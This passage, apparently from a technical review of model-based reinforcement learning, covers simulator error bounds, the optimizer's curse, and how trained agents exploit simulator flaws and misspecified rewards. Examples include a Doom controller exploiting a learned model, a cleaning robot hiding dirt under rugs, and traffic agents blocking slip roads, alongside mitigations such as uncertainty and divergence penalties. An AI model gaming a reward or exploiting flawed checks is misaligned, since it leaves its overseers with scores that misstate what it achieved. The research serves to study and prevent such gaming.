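The average error in the lemma covers only the situations this policy reaches, and another policy may reach different ones. Suppose a simulator has no error on dry floors and a one-step error of 0.1 on wet ones. The old policy spent 0.1% of its steps on wet floors, so the average error in its records is 0.0001 and the bound is about 1. A new policy takes a short cut through the kitchen and spends 10% of its steps on wet floors. With the same simulator, its average error is 0.01 and its bound is 99.

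*Coverage* is how well the data or the simulator represents the situations that the agent under test will reach. Chen and colleagues measure it by dividing how often the new policy reaches each situation by how often that situation appears in the old data. If the largest ratio is $\kappa$, the new policy's average error is at most $\kappa$ times the average in the old data. For the wet floors, $\kappa$ is 100. If only the new policy enters the kitchen, the ratio is infinite, and a perfect score on the old data guarantees nothing about the new policy. Dann and colleagues similarly point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Training in a simulator can produce such a policy.

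Coverage also matters when engineers use a simulator to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr show that, in the real environment, the policy that looks best in the simulator falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of the two policies' model gaps, the differences between their simulated and real performance. If each gap is at most 1, the shortfall is at most 2. The simulator therefore has to be accurate in the states both policies visit, but nobody knows in advance which policy is best.

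A simulator with known errors may still be a better source of training data than accurate records with poor coverage. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested a stock simulator against two deployments of new ordering policies at a major retailer. They restarted it from the real state every week and gave it the real demand and delivery times, but its figure for total deliveries was still off by an average of 13.2% in one deployment and 11.8% in the other. They then trained two copies of a program that forecasts deliveries, one on simulated runs of each new policy and the other on real records from earlier policies, which were more accurate but did not show how the new policies would order. The errors of the copy trained on simulated runs were 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points smaller in the first deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 points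 smaller in the second.

### Worst cases and practical uses

These bounds describe the worst simulator with a given error, and few real simulators are likely to be that bad. Many errors concern things like the warning light, and others partly cancel out. A bound of 99 therefore means only that the one-step error is not enough to rule out a loss that large. It is not evidence that the real loss will be near 99.

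The formulas are more useful for planning, because they show how accurate a simulator would have to be before its error alone was enough to judge an agent's real-world performance, and how much a shorter task would help. With an error of 0.01 in every situation, the fixed-length bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a run of 100 steps, but only 0.45 out of 10 for a run of 10 steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time because of this growth. The agent then needs a separate estimate of what follows the last simulated step, and that estimate can also be wrong.

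Jiang's identity can also help engineers decide where to test. The effect of an error is the probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state, times the difference in value between that state and the right one, times how often the policy reaches the situation where the error occurs. Falls, stock-outs and crashes deserve attention even when they are rare, because they greatly affect later reward. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator. Engineers can find those situations before running the policy in reality, but they still need real data from them to measure the error.

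A simulator that is too inaccurate to trust can still reduce the noise in real trials. Suppose that a robot's few real trials started on easy ground, and that simulated runs from the same starting points score 5 above the simulator's long-run average. Subtracting 5 from the real average corrects for some of that luck. A simulator that always scores 20 too high gives the same correction, because the 20 is in both simulated figures and cancels. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the updates of a learning algorithm.

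### Why engineers seldom measure the one-step error

To apply the lemma, an engineer needs to know the model's one-step error, which is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below 0.0001 per step, an engineer has to observe about 30,000 steps without a fall. This takes ten minutes for a robot that takes 50 control steps a second, but a shop that orders once a week would need more than 570 years to observe as many steps. Those steps test the probability of only one event, while total variation distance depends on the probability of every possible next state in every situation. In Kearns and Singh's proof, the number of visits required to each state grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the visits by 16. When the state is a camera image, the same situation may never occur twice. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the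 one-step errors of their simulated city, and say that their bound therefore gives no numerical guarantee.

Engineers usually measure the distance between the predicted and actual next state instead. Jiang points out that a small distance does not imply a small total variation distance. If a knee joint will be at 10.0 degrees and the model predicts exactly 10.1, the actual and predicted distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The near miss is harmless if value changes smoothly with the angle. If a miss of one degree changes the simulated value of the next state by at most 2, an average miss of 0.1 degrees limits the total error to 0.99 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 19.8. But value does not change smoothly when a robot is about to tip over, because a tenth of a degree can determine whether it earns any more reward.

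Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested how well the usual check, one-step error, indicates the quality of a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Among 57 trained models, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error after 100 steps, with a rank correlation of −0.50. This happened because some models had been trained only on recorded states. They were slightly more accurate one step ahead, but a running simulator has to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions, which these models had not been trained on. After 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, their errors were about twice as large as those of models trained on their own predictions. One-step error did rank compressed copies of a single model well, so it is more reliable for detecting damage to a model than for choosing how to train one.

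Even testing predictions eight steps ahead did not show which simulators would produce a robot that walks. Singh made 18 copies of a released simulator and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained walking policies in the copies and tested the policies in a separate physics simulation. The original simulator had produced policies that walked, but 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed.

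## Why does training an agent in a model enlarge the effect of the model's errors?

The simulation lemma bounds the model gap for a policy chosen in advance. But engineers usually choose a policy because it scored well in the simulator, and a training algorithm keeps changing the policy to raise that score. Both steps favour policies whose simulator scores are too high. Even if the simulator's scores are right on average across all policies, the score of the trained policy can therefore be far too high.

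### Choosing the best of many estimates

Suppose the owner of the shop has ten ordering policies, each of which would actually earn 90 a week. A simulator gives an unbiased estimate of what each would earn, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The owner picks the policy with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 105 on average, because the highest of ten estimates is usually too high, but the shop will still earn 90 a week.

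Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated its size. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the higher of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. The same calculation gives 2.5 for the highest of 100 and 3.2 for the highest of 1,000.

A short proof covers any unbiased errors. Write $v$ for the true value of an option and $\hat v$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

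$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error for one fixed option. That error averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and it falls to 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which gave 0.22 and 0.05 and so made the effect seem to fade much faster than it does.

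Errors that all the options share do not cause the curse. If a simulator adds 20 to every policy's earnings, its forecasts are wrong, but choosing the top policy does not add to the error. Versions of one policy saved during a single training run have similar errors, so a thousand of them count as far fewer than a thousand independent candidates.

When ten policies are equally good, the owner expects too much of the chosen policy but loses nothing by choosing it. If some estimates are noisier than others, the owner may choose a worse policy, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be the highest. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value the owner would have expected beforehand, and to shrink noisier estimates more. Suppose policies earn 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 120 with an error of 10 then shrinks to 105, while an estimate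 of 130 with an error of 20 shrinks to 98, so the first policy is the better choice despite its lower raw estimate. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where the probabilities for this calculation would come from, which is a fair question for a new kind of policy with no track record.

Running the winning policy again in the same simulator removes only the part of the overestimate that came from luck in the first runs, because the simulator's errors affect the new runs too.

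### Simulation optimisation bias

Robot engineers face a version of the curse when they are unsure of a physical quantity such as friction. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it *simulation optimisation bias*. They treat masses, friction and delays as random draws from a range that also contains the real robot's values. If an engineer trains on $n$ simulators with parameters $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the bias is

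$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)\Big] - \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

where $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\theta$ in simulator $\xi$. The first term is the best score that training could reach on the sampled simulators, averaged over the possible samples. The second is the best average that any policy could achieve over the whole range. The bias is never negative, and Muratore and colleagues show that the first term cannot rise as $n$ grows.

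For example, suppose a delivery robot's floor is equally likely to be dry or wet. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, an average of 6. Driving slowly earns 7 on either, so the best achievable average is 7. An engineer who trains the robot on one randomly chosen floor will see a score of 10 if it is dry and 7 if it is wet. That averages 8.5, so the bias is 1.5. With two randomly chosen floors, the bias falls to 0.75, because driving fast scores best only if both are dry.

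### When training seeks out the errors

Choosing from a fixed list can only reward errors that the list happens to contain. Training can create new policies that produce larger errors. For any policy $\pi$,

$$P_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = P_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \text{model gap}(\pi)$$

Training raises an agent's simulated score, which equals its real-world score plus the simulator's error in scoring it. The simulated score alone doesn't show which of the two has grown. An unskilled agent can raise it in many ways that also improve its real-world performance. Once those improvements become hard to find, exploiting an error in the simulator may be the easiest remaining way to score more.

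Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the best-known early demonstration of this effect in *World Models*. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a neural network to predict what happens next, and then trained a small controller using only the network's predictions. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. It could also move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form, though neither trick works in the real game.

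Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the learned game is. The real scores are averages over 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful for playing it. Raising the temperature made the learned game more random and the tricks harder to find. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained in it beat the best score on a public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30, the learned game was harder still. The controller trained there scored lower in the real game than the one trained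 at 1.15, but its results varied much less from one game to the next.

The top row is weak evidence of exploitation because at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so even a controller that had not learned to exploit the model would score almost perfectly. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, although the controller could also read the learned game's internal memory, which made such exploits easier to find. The table also shows that Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find out which temperature worked best.

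Engineers now train robots in much larger models that generate video of what a robot arm will do. These models tend to predict success too often because, as *VLAW* (2026) notes, successful demonstrations dominate their training data. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four released models and found that they made success-like predictions for actions known to fail. In tests on a physical arm, a model further trained on successes alone made such predictions for 90% of failures. Including counterfactual failures, which show what goes wrong when the robot acts differently, in the further training cut this to 33%. Counterfactual failures also taught the model to distinguish success from failure far better than the same number of new failures from the robot's own attempts did. *WoVR* (2026) warns that if a model shows false successes, reinforcement learning can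 reward the agent for producing more of them.

A more general result comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which two rewards disagree about which of two policies is better. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Apart from trivial cases in which all policies score the same, a model is unexploitable only if its ranking of the policies exactly matches the real one. This does not show that training will find a reversed pair, or that the loss will be large if it does. For a looser standard, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

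### Looking for the worst policy first

Engineers can try to find a simulator's errors before an agent learns to exploit them. Dann and colleagues start by comparing four standards a simulator could meet.

| What the simulator has to match | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whole runs, under every policy | Infeasible in large environments |
| Each next step, in the situations that relevant policies reach | Can spend effort on details that do not affect reward |
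| The return of every policy of interest | Needs a search through the policies |
| Only the best achievable return | The policy that looks best may do badly in reality |

They reject the last standard as far too weak. A simulator could forecast the shop's best possible profit correctly and still attribute it to the wrong ordering policy. For practical use they recommend a version of the second standard that gives more weight to errors affecting value. Their main objective, however, comes from the third:

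$$\min_{\hat M}\, \max_{\pi}\, \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

Here $M$ is the real environment, $\hat M$ is the simulator, and $V_\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. The formula describes a two-player game. One player picks the policy for which the simulator's predicted return is least accurate, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error.

Checking every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment, but its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error there. It therefore learns to visit the places where the simulator is most wrong. They measure the error by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far the predicted next states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. If moving the next state by one unit changes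 its simulated value by at most $L$, then

$$\max_{\pi} \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big| \;\le\; \gamma\, L\, V^*_{\text{err}}$$

where $V^*_{\text{err}}$ is the largest discounted total of error that any policy can collect. In the earlier knee-joint example, an average miss of 0.1 degrees limited the forecast error to 19.8 for one policy. That miss adds up to a discounted total of 10 degrees, so if no policy can collect more than 10, the same limit holds for every policy.

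Dann and colleagues describe the two searches as equivalent, but the theorem gives only an upper limit. The policy that collects the most error may collect it from something harmless, such as a swinging cable, while another policy collects less error but loses more reward.

The method trains a network called a critic to tell real transitions from simulated ones. A policy then collects data where the critic finds the largest differences, and the simulator trains on that data. On five simulated control tasks, this reduced errors in the most sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On one of the tasks, a pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 even though the error in sensitive situations more than halved. The comparison model had trained only on the original data, which contained few such situations, so part of the advantage may come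 simply from better data.

A second experiment tested whether policies trained only in the learned simulator would work outside it. After a million steps of data collection, the policies scored close to the maximum on all four tasks. A more conventional simulator, trained on data from an agent pursuing reward, produced poor policies on three of the four. But the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo. A physical robot could break if it were sent to wherever its model is most wrong for a million steps.

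### Ensembles and penalties

An easier way to find doubtful predictions is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on different samples of the same data. Their predictions are usually similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, end a simulated run when the estimated uncertainty is too high at one step or has built up too much over the run. The agent then has less opportunity to earn reward from the least reliable predictions, which should bring its predicted score closer to the realised one. They report that a one-wheeled racing robot trained this way substantially outperformed a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving.

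Disagreement between models is a good warning only if the models are flexible enough to fit the environment, an assumption that Frauenknecht and colleagues state. If every model in the shop's ensemble leaves out late lorries, they can all make the same wrong forecast.

Other methods let the simulated run continue but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one order has a predicted profit of 100 and an uncertainty of 2, and a larger order has a predicted profit of 110 and an uncertainty of 15. With a penalty of 1 per unit of uncertainty, the scores are 98 and 95, so the agent chooses the smaller order. This protects the shop if the forecast of 110 is much too high, but costs it 8 a week if the larger order would have earned 108. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot video models, using a separate network to score how unreliable each short piece of generated video is and adjusting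 the reward based on that score.

Engineers can also limit how far the new policy moves from one that imitates demonstrations. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), training in the model with a moderate limit consistently improved on the imitating policy. With a loose limit, training made the policy worse than the one it started from.

Caution has another drawback when the cautious policy also collects the data. Chen and colleagues point out that it avoids uncertain situations, so the model never improves there, yet a slip or a bad sensor reading may still put the robot in one. They therefore train two policies. The main policy is penalised for uncertainty, while an explorer is rewarded for reaching uncertain situations from which the main policy could recover. The explorer acts for 150 steps of a 500-step episode, in short bursts, and only the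 main policy is deployed. Chen and colleagues report better imitation with the same amount of real experience, but these tests too were in simulation.

Some researchers doubt that explicit penalties are necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead develops a Bayesian method that uses long simulated runs to learn from fixed records.

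### Short runs and varied simulators

Short simulated runs give the model's errors less time to build up and the agent less opportunity to exploit them. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe MBPO, a widely used method that starts each simulated run from a state recorded in the real environment and mixes the simulated steps with real data. The agent therefore keeps returning to situations that really occurred. *WISE* (2026) similarly uses short simulated runs for robot arms, to compare possible actions at selected moments of a real task.

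Short runs can keep the gap small even without a penalty. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, and found only small differences. The paper attributes this to the agent looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gave it a chance to correct for errors. This result from one task shows that exploitation is avoidable, but not that it is rare. However, Frauenknecht and colleagues note that short runs can lead to short-sighted decisions. If a large milk order pays off only after ten weeks, a three-week simulation will include its cost but miss most of its benefit.

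*Domain randomisation* trains one policy across many versions of a simulator, with different masses, friction or delays, so a trick that works in only one version adds little to the average score. Muratore and colleagues tested this on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation worked on the real machines in most cases.

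*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that if there are finitely many possible simulators, or if they vary smoothly enough, the total loss of a policy trained with domain randomisation, compared with the best policy for the real machine, grows more slowly than the length of the task. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. This does not help if the range of simulators leaves out something important about the real machine.

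With a wide range, a policy has to cope with every kind of floor and may drive slowly on all of them. In Muratore and colleagues' tests, one of the randomised methods was trained to do well in difficult conditions and performed somewhat worse in normal ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues say it is tedious to find a range wide enough for transfer but not so wide that the robot becomes overcautious.

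### Testing the policy that training finds

As with the wet floors, checking a simulator's accuracy against old records does not test it in states missing from those records, and training favours policies that visit states where the simulator is too optimistic. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. The objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues found on cartpole also appeared on a simulated running robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports correlations as low as 0.07 on that robot between a model's fit and the reward it led to.

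Engineers therefore need to run the trained policy in the real environment and compare its score with the one the simulator predicted. They can also use those runs to improve the simulator, as VLAW does by adding the robot's real successes and failures to the simulator's training data. But if they then train the policy further, the earlier comparison no longer covers it, because the changed policy may visit new situations.

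Dann and colleagues suggest also reporting the simulator's worst error over a set of policies not used to build it. The set should include policies trained hard in the simulator, because random or cautious ones may never reach the errors that training exploits.

Real trials are noisy too, so the optimizer's curse can also affect their results. If engineers test ten equally good policies in reality with a standard error of 10 each and report the best result, they will overstate that policy's performance by about 15 on average. They should run new trials of the chosen policy and estimate its performance from those alone.

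## When does a higher reward stop meaning a better outcome?

Even when the simulator is exact, so the model gap is zero, an agent can earn almost the maximum reward and achieve nothing if the reward is wrong. Osei (2026) shows this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* with a simulated room of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares with no visible dirt, excluding the bin's square. The true reward counts the loads that reach the bin.

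Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran each in 20 random layouts.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hides dirt under rugs | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Carries dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

Twenty squares look clean before the robot moves, so hiding all the dirt adds 4 to the proxy and nothing to the true reward. Carrying the dirt away adds 3.9 to the proxy and 3.6 to the true reward. The difference of 0.3 is dirt that the robot was still holding when its 40 steps ran out. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or on the robot, so the reward gap, counted in pieces of dirt, equals the number of pieces under rugs or on the robot.

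Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's count in one fixed layout. It finished with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. A second agent also lost 2 points for each piece of dirt that it covered or was still holding at the end. It finished with the same proxy reward and a true reward of 2. However, Osei knew which tricks to penalise. The second agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of genuine cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

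### Which rewards can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected return under each reward. Osei's two policies meet this definition by a margin of 0.1. Two policies that tied under either reward would not meet it.

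Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never lowers the value to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though it is worth 1 to the owner and they are worth 2.

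The first of these proxies is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A policy of cleaning the attic with probability 0.1 has an expected reward of 0.1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the random policy.

If a proxy reward ranks policies at all differently from the true reward, some policy will score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start to decide which to follow. As the chance of following the best policy rises from 0 to 100%, both expected rewards rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest. Any third policy therefore ties with one such mixture on the proxy and with one on the true reward. If it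 ties with the 60% mixture on the proxy but the 40% mixture on the true reward, then it scores higher than the 50% mixture on the proxy and lower on the true reward. To avoid such reversals, every policy must tie with the same mixture under both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to extend the result to policies that randomise afresh at each step. They also show that it holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Apart from rewards that score every policy the same, the one exception is when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies that behave differently. There is then always a proxy that ignores some of the differences in true reward without reversing any. A neural network can usually vary its probabilities continuously,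 so it is not restricted to such a list.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It treats a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as just as damaging as one with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes will not also solve climate change. Neither this theorem nor the similar one about exploitable world models shows that training will find a reversal or that the loss would be large.

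### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines the route that training takes. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected return is then the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by its reward. The frequencies that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in one direction through it. The angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

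We can extend the shop example to two dimensions, using invented figures. Suppose the shop has room for ten crates of milk and ten crates of bread close to its sell-by date. Each crate of milk adds 2 to both takings and the real outcome. Each crate of bread adds 1 to takings but lowers the real outcome by 1 because of refunds and lost customers. From empty shelves, takings rise most steeply when the shop adds two crates of milk for every crate of bread.

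| Stage of training | Milk | Bread | Takings (proxy) | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk shelf full | 10 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| End | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Every crate of bread raises takings but worsens the real outcome. At first, the gains from milk hide this damage. Once the milk shelf is full, training can raise takings only by adding bread, so the real outcome falls. Karwowski and colleagues describe this as training hitting a face of the solid and turning to follow it. A fall after such a turn is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is wider. It also becomes more likely with more training, because each further step brings less proxy reward for the same amount of change in behaviour.

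They tested how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward, using thousands of small artificial environments. The true rewards were drawn at random, and each proxy was a mix of the true reward and a second random reward. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost all of these proxies were hackable, yet optimising most of them did not lower the true reward. This is because a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, while each experiment examined only the policies along one optimisation path. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% does not show how often a designer's own reward would fail.

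The geometry also leads to a rule for when to stop. In the shop, the first stage raises takings by 2.24 per unit of distance travelled on the graph of milk against bread, and the second by only 1. The rule is to stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below

$$\sin(\theta) \times \text{the steepest possible gain}$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The actual angle in the shop is 53 degrees. With that value the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, so training stops when the milk shelf is full and the real outcome is 15. An owner who wrongly put the angle at no more than 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.76 and carry on to the end.

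Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any drop if the assumed angle is large enough, and it did so in all their experiments. But the rule has to be safe for every possible true reward within that angle, so it can stop too early for the actual one. For example, if milk were really worth 1 a crate and bread 2, the true reward would still lie within 53 degrees of takings, but stopping at the same point would earn 20 out of a possible 30. In their tests the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That loss is worth accepting only where a drop would be very harmful.

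### Proxies that are accurate under the old policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking by requiring the proxy and the true reward to be correlated in the situations that a *base policy* reaches, such as the way people normally drive. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The proxy and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders without either policy having a lower true reward than the base policy.

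One test simulated a motorway where a few self-driving cars help regulate the traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But an agent trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

The same weakness affects reward models trained on human ratings, even those that are accurate on their test data. Suppose a learned reward is 10 too high in 0.1% of the situations in the data and exact in the rest, so its average error is 0.01. A policy that spends all its time in the situations where the reward is too high encounters them 1,000 times as often as they occur in the data, and its predicted reward is 10 too high.

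The coverage problem also applies to errors in the reward, with the same limits. A policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best policy. If every situation makes up at least 0.1% of the data, an average reward error of 0.00001 keeps the regret per step below about 0.02. Without such coverage, regret can be very large even when the average error is that small.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting situations much more often than the base policy does. They measure the change by the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence), which compares how often the two policies take each action in each state:

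$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\frac{\text{frequency under the new policy}}{\text{frequency under the base policy}} - 1\right]$$

If $g$ is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $r$ is the correlation, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. For example, take a correlation of 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.4 with a divergence of 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A proxy gain of 1 with a divergence of 4 looks better, but the lower limit is now −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the one it replaced.

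They tried the remedy in five environments. The scores below are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
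| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced worse results than the base policy in every environment. With the penalty, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that came from training on the true reward for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for the pandemic, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do.

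Penalising changes in the agent's individual actions was less effective. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed any single action but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Agents trained with this penalty did not clearly outperform the base policy in the insulin task or the pandemic task. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

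### Training against the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' method still trains on one fixed proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They derive the worst case exactly, which also gives a slightly tighter guarantee:

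$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

In the two examples above, the lower limits rise from 0.125 to 0.14 and from −0.25 to −0.24.

Their agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true rewards. The better worst-case scores are unsurprising, since they trained their agents for the worst case. Part of the improvement came from longer training of the neural network that both methods use to estimate how far the agent has moved from the base policy. Training this network for longer made the older method more robust too.

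The designer also has to supply the correlation. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. They also cannot bound the loss in situations that the base policy never reaches, because a correlation measured under that policy gives no information about the reward there. They excluded runs that reached such situations from their worst-case scores and reported separately how often those runs occurred.

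A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out bizarre worst cases and lets the designer see which feature the agent is most likely to neglect. The second version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list.

### Rare errors of enormous size

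Companies that train language models on human preferences usually apply a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this penalty may not be enough. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how likely very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

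Suppose an answer has an error larger than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new policy gives such answers more often and otherwise behaves like the original model.

| Size of error | Frequency in the original model | Frequency in the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
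| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

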